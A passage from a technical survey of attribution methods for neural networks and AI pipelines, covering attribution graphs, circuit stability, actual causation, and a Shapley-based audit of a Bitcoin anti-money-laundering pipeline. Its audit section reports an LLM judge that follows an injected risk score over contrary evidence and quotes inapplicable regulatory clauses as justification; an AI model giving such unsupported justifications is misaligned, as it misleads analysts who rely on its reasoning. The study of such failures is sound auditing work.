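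$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0.75&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0.75&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of $B$ gives the influence on the output. The feature has 0.75, and the token has 1, made up of 0.25 directly and 0.75 through the feature. Flow is conserved here because the feature passes all of its 0.75 back to its source. However, $B$ doesn't keep the signs. It would be the same if the feature had lowered the output by 3 instead of raising it, so a user has to check the original edge weights to see whether the feature raised or lowered the output.

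Now suppose an error node supplies half of the feature's input. The token's influence falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the error node gets the other 0.375. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to tokens instead of error nodes, here 0.625. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the explained share of each node's direct inputs, with more weight on more influential nodes. All of the output's direct inputs are explained but only half of the feature's are, so completeness is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) / 1.75, or about 0.79.

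Ameisen and colleagues report similar figures for an example prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness fell only to 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. The separate transcoders tend to produce longer chains of features, which probably creates more steps where errors can enter. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on two small public models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Because the models and prompts differ between the two papers, the difference in scores isn't a reliable measure of progress.

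Pruning lowers the scores because removed nodes count as errors. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence, which typically removes nine in ten nodes. In one example, where the model had to complete an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default graph of 55 nodes.

### Does the substitute work like the original?

A complete graph can still describe the wrong mechanism, because it is a graph of the replacement model rather than the original. One simple check is to run the replacement model without the frozen values or the error terms. When this was done for the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure might be higher on easier text.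 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still cites the 50% figure.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) helps explain how a transcoder can imitate each layer fairly well and still produce an inaccurate final output. The paper distinguishes reconstruction (accuracy at each layer) from replacement (accuracy of the final output). Transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two variants built from the model's own neurons, but their final outputs were further from the original model's than those of any neuron variant. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also argues for tracing through neurons. However, Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found features clearly better than neurons on their measures of accuracy and interpretability, so whether to trace through features or neurons is still an open question.

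Ameisen and colleagues also tested individual edges and paths. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on the features downstream. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. However, they kept attention frozen during the test, so a feature's direct effect on another was almost certain to agree with the graph, as they acknowledge. Only the indirect effects are a real test, which makes the correlation somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds.

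The most demanding test compares how the substitute and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer after the disturbance, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). But the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the differences compounded over later layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs more often, but their responses to disturbances were no more faithful and in some respects worse. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy over a few layers than over many.

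The method fails on some prompts. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused. A subtler problem is that the graph leaves out inactive features unless a researcher already suspects them and adds them. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, and switching them off may lead to a made-up answer.

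### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention keeps the arithmetic simple, but the resulting graph shows what a head moved and not why the head attended to that position. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show how the model found that word among all the others. Likewise, when Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model selected 1945.

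Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. A head decides where to look by comparing a query, computed at the position that needs information, with a key at each position that might supply it. Before normalisation, the score for query position $q$ and key position $k$ is

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

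where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions. On the right, $i$ runs over the active features at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position, each with an activation $a$ and a direction $v$. The score becomes a sum of credits for pairs of features.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of a small group of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to options with a feature that marks correct answers. Weakening this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one shifted the model's answer.

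This explanation gets complicated when two layers are far apart, because the number of sequences of heads that information can pass through grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by extracting features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But they give up the transcoder, which provided a linear path through the MLP layers, so credits may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt in question. The scores also don't fully explain attention. Positions compete for a head's attention, and finding out why the head didn't attend to another position still takes manual inspection.

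Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. In ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions than the ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The resulting explanation is shorter, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, early 2026) still describes a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes a way to split the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

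### Recursive credit without a substitute

UNPACK, an algorithm by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, sends credit back through attention without training a second network. It treats attention heads and MLP layers as lookups. Each lookup compares its input with a set of keys and adds up the corresponding values, weighted by how well the keys match. UNPACK keeps these weights fixed as they were in a single run. It divides a component's credit among the values it selected, then among the earlier components that helped build each value or its match. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

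Chen, Plaat and van Stein chose to divide the credit in an attention head equally among the query, key and value paths. The network's structure doesn't determine this split, but they report stable results across the alternative settings they tried.

Like relevance propagation, UNPACK must handle contributions that nearly cancel. In the loan example with a cut-off at 700, contributions of 10 and −8 points split a credit of 1 into 5 and −4. UNPACK limits the size of these credits by dividing by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. In this example, the divisor would be 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 instead of 2, giving credits of 0.69 and −0.56. These are less extreme, but they add up to 0.14 instead of 1, so conservation is only approximate when contributions cancel strongly.

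Chen, Plaat and van Stein checked the method in three ways:

| What UNPACK measures | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of links between components | Effect of cutting a component's links, in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters | Rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers |
| Routes through attention heads | Three known connections in GPT-2 small | Expected heads found in at least 95% of attempts |
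| Credit of input tokens | Erasing tokens in order of credit, on 300 sentences | Score of 0.085, against 0.084 for the best rival and −0.001 for a random order |

The known connections come from a standard test called indirect object identification. Given the text "Alice and Bob went to a shop, and Bob gave a drink to", a good model should continue with "Alice". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this ability to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small by altering activations on individual edges and measuring the effect.

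UNPACK doesn't alter anything, so a large credit shows that a component contributed to the calculation, but not that the answer depended on it. In the experiments, components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the task was present. When Chen, Plaat and van Stein used comparison prompts with no repeated name, the heads and other components that Wang's interventions had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared on the relevant routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in the first layer barely changed. The first layer seems to act as a constant background. Distinguishing contribution from dependence required a matched comparison prompt, which some tasks don't have.

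### Learning which parts a task needs

Attribution graphs and UNPACK start from a single prompt. Other researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on a whole task. They usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the network, which means replacing its components' outputs with averages or with values from a different prompt.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for each component or edge directly from this kind of test. At each training step, the algorithm picks a random circuit size $k$ and keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring parts running normally. It moves the others towards their values on a contrasting prompt, then adjusts the scores so that the network still favours the original answer. Ranking the parts by score gives a circuit of every size, each contained in the next larger one.

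This method has the highest average score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four language models and several tasks. It scores 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. The score measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer relative to the full model, averaged over circuit sizes, so a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. This is impressive as localisation, but the circuits do not closely match the full model.

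Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25. They propose a second measure, which counts how often the circuit rates the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight, and they report strong results on it too.

### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much circuits change when the data or settings change. They began with exact interventions in GPT-2 small, setting one edge at a time to its value on an altered prompt. The effect of an edge varied between prompts for the same task, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Exact interventions are slow, so most studies estimate the effects from gradients. The standard deviation of these estimates often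 exceeded their mean.

Méloux and colleagues then resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for the circuit again, using three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges each would mean sharing about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average of 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores at least 0.8 under resampling.

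Settings mattered even more in some cases. In a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a year later than a given one, two versions of the same method produced circuits with 10 and 28 edges. The circuits disagreed with the full model in 20% and 19% of cases, but their index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges. The index counts all edges equally, so the circuits could share the important edges and differ only in unimportant ones. Readers can't check this when a study reports only one circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues more generally that preserving a behaviour doesn't identify a unique circuit.

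The score of a fixed circuit also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, even those outside the circuit, which can inflate the score. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), the score of one published circuit dropped sharply when the test ablated edges only at the token positions that the circuit specified. It rose sharply when the test substituted averages instead of values from other prompts.

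### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A circuit can also reproduce the model's correct answers but not its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested four circuits for the task with Alice and Bob. They reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuit that researchers had found by hand recovered 95.6% of the model's average preference for the right name but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors, so someone investigating a failure would learn little from it. A circuit for a programming task showed no such gap, reproducing 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct choices.

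An incomplete circuit can still give the right output if the effects of the components left out of it cancel. Suppose three components add 2, 4 and −4 to the score of the correct answer. Removing the second and third together leaves the total at 2, so the first component looks like the whole circuit. But removing only the second would lower the total to −2, and removing only the third would raise it to 6, so both affect the answer. The usual test misses this because it removes everything outside the circuit at once. A search through thousands of components has many chances to find sets that cancel, especially if it optimises the final output directly.

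Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a stricter requirement to rule this out. Removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts, fully or partially, should leave the output unchanged. Since nobody can test every combination, they test random ones and use an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination.

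They built this requirement into a method that divides a network's weights, including those in its attention layers, into simple pieces. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. With the same number of active pieces, the decomposition damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the standard way, but that clear advantage disappeared when the methods used the same training objectives.

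Random removals raised the model's prediction error, or loss, only from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did much more damage. The divergence between the altered and original outputs, which would be 0 if they were identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160. They also say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so failing at 160 steps doesn't by itself show that the explanation is wrong.

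## Which component made a particular decision?

A pipeline with a handful of named components is much easier to test than a neural network with thousands of parts, because an auditor can run every on-off combination. Chaughule and colleagues use this in decision-source attribution, a protocol for finding which component produced a decision. The auditor replaces the outputs of chosen components, reruns the rest of the pipeline and checks whether the decision changes.

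The audited pipeline looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, and another model scores the wallets linked to it. A language-model agent called the investigator gathers evidence, and a compliance agent retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents. A third language model, the judge, reads all this and gives a verdict. If the clauses the judge cites don't support its flag, a component called the gate cancels the flag. Finally, a fixed rule called the override flags the case anyway if a linked wallet scores at least 0.90. The analyst gets the judge's written justification, which cites regulations, but the override may have made the decision.

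### What happens when a component is off?

A null policy is the output that the rest of the pipeline receives when the auditor switches a component off. It must be something the next component can accept. In the Bitcoin pipeline, a switched-off judge abstains, a switched-off gate lets every flag through, and a switched-off override never fires. Chaughule and colleagues choose the null policies before computing any component's credit, because the choice can change the result, as the default credit score of 550 did in the loan example.

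They also name the event they are explaining, since a component can determine one event and be irrelevant to another. Suppose a version of the pipeline sends supported flags to investigators and unsupported ones to a reviewer. The gate then determines who looks at the case, but not whether a human sees it.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, objects to removing steps at all, because a system that lacks a step is in a situation it doesn't normally encounter. Mahale would instead resample the step's output from the same model. This works for a language model whose output varies, but a fixed rule gives the same output every time, so its measured effect would be zero however many cases it decides. Mahale recognises this problem and recommends reporting how often the new output differed from the original. For a pipeline that mixes models and rules, null policies seem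 more practical, as long as they are realistic.

### Causes of a single decision

The protocol's first layer concerns one case. Let $Y_A(x)$ be 1 if event $A$ happened in case $x$ and 0 otherwise. Component $c_i$, with null policy $\nu_i$, is a but-for cause if

$$Y_A(x) \neq Y_A(x;\, do(c_i = \nu_i))$$

with every other component at its value in the trace. Courts use the same test, but it fails when two causes are each sufficient, like the fraud and credit flags in the loan example.

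Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation allows the test under a contingency, in which some other components take values they did not actually have. Chaughule and colleagues use the 2005 version, which has two main conditions:

- Under the contingency, changing the component's output changes the event.
- With the component at its actual output, the event stays as it was under any part of the contingency, even if one resets any of the intermediate variables to their values in the trace.

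The credit flag passes if the contingency is that the fraud flag is down. To measure how much the contingency had to change, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the event depends on this one. Something that isn't a cause gets 0. Each loan flag gets 1/2. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must change before any single vote matters, so each voter gets 1/6. In a 6–5 election each of the six winning voters gets 1.

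The six voters' degrees add up to 6, so these numbers are not shares. But they distinguish two cases that the Shapley value treats alike. If the bank refuses only when both flags are up, each flag is a but-for cause and has responsibility 1, while its Shapley credit is still 1/2. However, the degree depends only on the smallest contingency, and *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) criticises it for ignoring how many contingencies there are.

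The second condition matters for preemption, where one cause acts before another can. In the puzzle of Suzy, Billy and the bottle, the outcome would depend on Billy's throw if Suzy hadn't thrown. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so Billy's throw fails the second condition. Suzy has responsibility 1/2 and Billy has 0, whereas the recursive Shapley value gave them 1/2 each.

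This result depends on the graph recording whether each rock hit the bottle. If the graph includes only the two throws and the bottle, both children count as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because it shifts the debate to which model best describes the situation. An auditor can often settle that question by reading the pipeline's code, which isn't possible for most events outside software.

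The definition is less settled. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) proposes a simpler version in which a contingency can hold variables only at their actual values. Under that version, the two loan flags are a cause only together. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and suggests judging definitions by their usefulness.

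### Credit across configurations

A single trace doesn't show how often a component would act if the pipeline ran again, since a language model may give a different verdict next time. The second layer therefore uses probabilities. The value of a set $S$ of components is the probability of the event when those components run and all others follow their null policies:

$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[Y_A\left(x;\, do(c_j = \nu_j \text{ for } j \notin S)\right)\right]$$

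The average is over the components' own randomness, $\varepsilon$. A component's credit is its Shapley value in this game, and a component that prevents the event gets negative credit.

To estimate the credits, Chaughule and colleagues run the investigation once per case and freeze the evidence. They sample the judge five times on that evidence, run the gate on each sample and evaluate all the combinations. All combinations use the same random seeds, so differences between them don't come from different draws.

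### Which route does the risk score take?

The third layer measures how an upstream signal reaches the decision. Both the judge and some of the fixed rules read the transaction's risk score. Chaughule and colleagues separate these two routes with Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is how the decision changes when the auditor gives a new score to the rules but leaves the judge with the old one, and the indirect effect is how it changes when only the judge receives the new score.

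### A gate that gets there first

Chaughule and colleagues found a clear case of disagreement between the first two layers by changing the override. In their variant, the override also clears any flag that passes the gate if every linked wallet scores below 0.50. They applied this rule to stored outputs from two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, which was possible because neither judge receives the rule as input.

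Consider a case where the judge always flags, the gate always cancels the flag, and the new rule would also have cleared it. The final decision is "not flagged". The only set of components that produces a flag is the judge alone, so $v$ is 1 for that set and 0 for every other. Here are the marginal contributions in each order:

| Order of switching on | Judge | Gate | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, gate, rule | +1 | −1 | 0 |
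| Judge, rule, gate | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each of the four other orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average over all six** | **+1/3** | **−1/6** | **−1/6** |

The rule gets −1/6 although it did nothing in the actual run. Its credit comes entirely from the ordering that places it after the judge and before the gate.

Actual causation assigns the rule zero responsibility. The rule passes the first condition because the decision would depend on it if the gate were off. But in the trace the rule never cleared a flag, because no flag reached it. Holding that fact fixed and switching the gate off lets the flag through, so the rule fails the second condition, as Billy did. The gate's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 because it is now a but-for cause only if the rule is also off.

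An auditor explaining this decision needs the actual cause, which is that the gate cancelled the flag. The Shapley credit is useful to an engineer who wants to retire the gate, because it shows that the rule would do some of the same work. This pattern occurred in eight combinations of case and judge. The new rule changed an outcome in only one case, where it lowered the probability of a flag from 0.20 to 0.

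### Who flagged the Bitcoin transactions?

The main audit used 120 cases from Elliptic++, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions. Forty were "hard cases" linked to wallets labelled illicit, and 80 were licit controls. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and its full prompt in view, the pipeline flagged a case with an average probability of 0.587. The credit for those flags was:

| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate |
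|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 licit controls | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The override accounts for about 94% of the total. The judge's share is about 20% and the gate's is about −15%, because the gate cancels most of the judge's flags. Every flag that earned the judge credit was a false alarm on a licit transaction, and the judge never flagged a hard case. The 95% confidence intervals for all cases don't overlap: 0.47 to 0.64 for the override, 0.09 to 0.15 for the judge and −0.12 to −0.06 for the gate.

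A large credit doesn't mean that the override was right. Its credit of 0.775 on the 40 hard cases implies that it fired on 31 of them, but only eight of the 40 transactions were themselves illicit, and it caught four of those. On a separate set of transactions, chosen so that the wallet model had not trained on their surroundings, all of the pipeline's flags came from the override. It flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 licit ones, and chance could easily produce that difference in rates.

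In an earlier version of the experiment, the judge appeared to have no effect. Nobody had set the length of its context window, so the server chose one based on available memory and silently truncated prompts that didn't fit. When Chaughule and colleagues reproduced this with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of the 120 cases. With 32,000 tokens, it returned one every time. The shorter window also made the judge's credit indistinguishable from zero (−0.012) and changed the gate's from negative to positive (+0.095).

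The original traces seemed to agree with the later result. The override was a but-for cause in all 70 flagged cases, while the judge was a but-for cause in at most six. Six is an upper bound because the pipeline stored the gate's result only when the gate fired, so the researchers had to consider every value consistent with the record. But a judge that can't read its instructions would produce the same pattern as a working judge whose verdict doesn't affect the decision. Attribution can show that a component had no influence but not why, so an auditor who finds a credit near zero should first check that the component works.

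### Does the judge read the evidence or the score?

Chaughule and colleagues then tested the judge alone, with the gate and override off. They gave it the same evidence twice, once with an injected risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. If the judge decided from the evidence, its verdict would not change.

They used 24 synthetic cases with known answers, 28 written cases covering 14 money-laundering patterns, and 24 real Bitcoin transactions, whose features are anonymous numbers. They also tried two prompts. The pipeline's own prompt tells the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier derived from the score, while a neutral prompt calls the score an uncertain estimate. The table shows by how many percentage points the flag rate rose with the higher score, with the pipeline prompt first and the neutral prompt after the slash:

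| Judge | Synthetic | Written | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 43 | 96 / 48 | 100 / 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 / 12 | 15 / 5 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 / 15 | 86 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 / 0 | 42 / 10 | 100 / 0 |

The deployed judge, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the score almost every time. The prompt explains part of this, but the effect stayed large with the neutral prompt. The larger models mostly ignored the score when the evidence was readable. On the Bitcoin data, all four models followed it completely with the pipeline prompt. Qwen2.5 14B never flagged anything with the neutral prompt, so its 0 there isn't a sign of good judgement.

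Relying on the score can be reasonable when the other evidence is a list of anonymous numbers and the detector is fairly good (AUC 0.87). It is harder to defend when readable evidence contradicts the score. In written cases where the injected score pointed the wrong way, the deployed judge followed it in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

In the full pipeline, this copying made little difference to the final flag. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nothing when given a score of 0.1 or 0.3 and everything at 0.7 or 0.9, but changing the score shifted the probability of a final flag by only 0.037. The gate let through 32 of 600 judge flags, and the override decided most of the rest. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, the shift was exactly zero.

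The pipeline can also escalate a flagged case to a suspicious activity report, which requires a risk score of at least 0.70. With the Llama judge, moving the score from 0.1 to 0.9 had a direct effect of 0.32 on the probability of a report and an indirect effect of zero. The indirect effect is zero because the rules allow no report at a score of 0.1, whatever the judge does, so it doesn't show that the judge is irrelevant. The probability of a report is a product of two terms, like recovery in the example of the drug and the aspirin. The remaining 0.09 of the total effect appears only when both the rules and the judge receive the higher score, because the score also influences which clauses the judge cites.

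### Real citations that don't apply

The pipeline checks that each quoted clause appears in a regulatory document. Chaughule and colleagues tested whether the clauses influenced the verdict by keeping the facts of each written case and replacing its clauses with ones for a different kind of money laundering. With the score hidden, the deployed judge still flagged 90% of the violating cases, compared with 100% with the correct clauses. Llama 3.1 70B flagged at least 97%. The rate fell sharply only for Qwen2.5 14B with the neutral prompt, from 99% to 41%.

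Of these flags, 50 of 123 from Llama 3.1 8B and 87 of 98 from Qwen2.5 14B quoted an inapplicable clause word for word as their basis. Every such quotation passed the check, which only searches for matching text. An analyst who looked up the citation would find the quoted text and might reasonably take it as support for the decision.

### Why hiding the score is not enough

As a remedy, Chaughule and colleagues built a "blind-first" version of the pipeline that hides the score from the judge and sends disagreements between the judge and the wallet rule to a human. Without the score, Llama 3.1 8B flagged every case, which suggests that low scores had previously made it less likely to flag transactions.

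Qwen2.5 14B looked more discerning, but it flagged 72% of samples from high-scoring licit cases and only 37% from low-scoring licit cases, even though the judge wasn't given the score. The difference probably came from the investigator, which had access to the score while gathering the evidence. A classifier using only the shape of the evidence, such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.80. Shuffling the group labels lowered the AUC to 0.49, about what guessing would give.

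The compliance agent's searches also contained traces of the score. On the written cases, its searches found 14% of the relevant clauses, while searches built from the facts of the case found 52%. The judge would be fully blind only if the investigator and compliance agent were blind too. Even the partial version had a serious drawback, since it sent 73% of samples from licit cases to a human with the Qwen judge and all of them with the Llama judge.

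### Checks on the method

Before applying the estimators to the pipeline, Chaughule and colleagues tested them on small systems whose answers they had worked out by hand. The code for actual causation gave 1/2 to each of two sufficient causes, 1/6 to each voter in the 11–0 election, and 0 to a variable that nothing reads. It was also correct on a gate model where omitting the second Halpern–Pearl condition gives a wrong answer. The Shapley code matched exact formulas for several simple games, and the mediation code recovered the effects in systems with only a direct route, only an indirect route, or an interaction between the two.

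The audit also includes 13 negative controls, each with a result that would count against the claim it tests. In one, the researchers changed the injected score in the blind-first pipeline, where the judge shouldn't see it. All 600 pairs of replies were identical, so the score wasn't leaking into the prompt by another route. Three of the controls can't fail unless the code has a bug. For example, a rule that doesn't fire on a case must get zero credit for it. Chaughule and colleagues mark these three separately and treat them only as software tests.

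They make the same distinction for their results. If the final flag is "judge or override" and the judge never flags, the override must get all the credit, regardless of the data. The early finding that the override decided everything therefore followed from the judge never flagging, and was not additional evidence about the override. Likewise, if escalation requires both the judge to flag and a rule to fire, the judge and the rule must share the credit equally by symmetry. By contrast, the split of +0.554, +0.119 and −0.087 depends on how often the judge flags and how often the gate cancels its flags.

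The main set contains only eight illicit transactions, and five judge samples per case leave wide uncertainty about any single case. The full audit used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model was used only in tests of the judge alone, where it often did better, so a stronger judge might change the split.

Because the evidence is frozen, the investigator is not a player in the credit game and gets no credit or blame, even though its evidence carried the hidden score. The credits therefore describe what happened after the investigation, not the pipeline as a whole. One of the investigator's tools also returned fields derived from the true labels in 17 of 154 investigations, but repeating those investigations without the fields changed only one case.

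### Interventions on other systems

Chaughule and colleagues applied simpler versions of their tests to two published systems, replacing the original language models with a small Llama model. One of the systems, OCR-APT, detects cyberattacks with a graph model and has a language model write a report on each suspicious group of events. When they gave the language model all 26 candidate groups, including 18 benign ones, it described every group as an attack, so only the graph model's selection separated attacks from normal activity.

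In RiskTagger, a language model grades how suspicious an Ethereum address is. Adding false high-risk tags changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses, but rerunning the system on identical inputs also changed 21. Without the rerun, an auditor could easily have mistaken random variation for an effect of the tags. The final label hardly changed in either test, because the code turns every grade into the same label.

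Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five common additions to a language-model agent, but measured average performance instead of individual decisions. On a question-answering benchmark, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning had −0.029. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with tools alone scored 0.233 over ten runs, compared with 0.177 when it had all five additions. These results give a developer reason to consider dropping the planning step, but they don't show whether planning spoiled a particular answer. The values also vary by task, with self-reflection close to zero on these questions but +0.065 on mathematics problems.

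For agents that take many steps, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws one step and lets the agent continue from there. All later steps change too, so an irrelevant early step can appear important because redrawing it gives the decisive step another chance to come out differently. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero.

Mahale uses a four-step chain to show how serious the problem is. Two steps do nothing, one retrieves a 0 or a 1 at random, and a later one copies that value correctly 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the copy. Suppose both are 1. If an auditor redraws an irrelevant step that comes before the retrieval, the retrieval also runs again, and the expected outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, the same drop as when the auditor redraws the retrieval itself.

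Reusing the original random draws for all later steps fixes this, since the irrelevant step then has an effect of zero. But a step with zero measured effect can still matter. In the one run in ten where the copying step reverses the value, the retrieved value and its copy always cancel, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The retrieval then has a measured effect of zero, although it influences the outcome by two routes. In 52 of 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule picked the copying step, where the outcome became fixed, while Mahale's measure picked the retrieval, whose value changed the outcome.

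*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses replay and also checks whether each component did its duty, which none of these methods do. It first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which deals with preemption. It then assigns each remaining command a degree of responsibility based on Halpern's 2015 definition, and checks whether each component broke a rule that applied to it. An omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, can also count as a cause.

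In tests on teams of language models solving mathematics problems, Du and Chen's system had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model that read the log. The comparison with Shapley values isn't quite fair, because the correct answers used for scoring were based on the same notion of duty and the same degree of responsibility as the system, so even a perfectly computed Shapley value would count as partly wrong. Without the duty check, the system's error rose to 0.408.

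Du and Chen's most useful test for other auditors may be their simulation of 300 accidents that nobody had caused. Their system identified no culprit in any of them, while the language models named one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

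## How are answers and failures traced when the stages exchange text?

G-DeepSHAP can pass attribution from one company to the next because a credit score is a number, so the attribution given to the score can be divided by the change in the score. If the credit company instead sends a written report, and a language model at the bank reads it and writes the decision, there is no numerical change to divide by. The distance between vectors representing the actual report and a baseline report is not a reliable substitute, because it needn't match what the bank's model responds to. Two reports that differ only by the word "not" can have similar vectors and lead to opposite decisions.

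Gradients don't solve this either, because they work inside a single language model, but models pass words to each other. A tiny change upstream either leaves the text as it was or switches a word. The effect of a text also depends on its apparent source as well as its wording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own earlier thoughts and messages from a user, a tool or a memory. This alone changed the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

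The remaining options are to change a piece of text and see how the later stages' output changes, or to have a reader, usually another language model, examine the trace and judge what caused the result. Researchers mostly change the text when tracing answers built on retrieved documents, and have the trace read when diagnosing failed agent runs.

### Removing passages and measuring the change

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into a language model's prompt. One can measure how much a passage mattered by removing it and generating the answer again. Slany, Amling and colleagues apply a similar method in *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG* to a financial auditing system in which several agents store their results in a database and a language model turns those results into text. They remove one agent's results at a time and define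 that agent's importance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original text and the new text.

In their worked example, someone asks for a summary of a researcher's publications on financial audits. Removing the publication's title gives a score of 0.40, the subject area 0.23 and the researcher's name 0.05. The name's low score is misleading because most of the wording survives without it, but the answer no longer says whose publication it is, which was part of the question. Regenerated text can also differ from the original by chance. In tests on 100 companies, Slany and colleagues found that the scores were not strictly additive, and they warn that the assumptions behind SHAP don't carry over easily to generated text.

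ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids comparing texts. It keeps the original answer and measures how probable that answer becomes when parts of the context are missing:

1. Split the context into sources, such as sentences.
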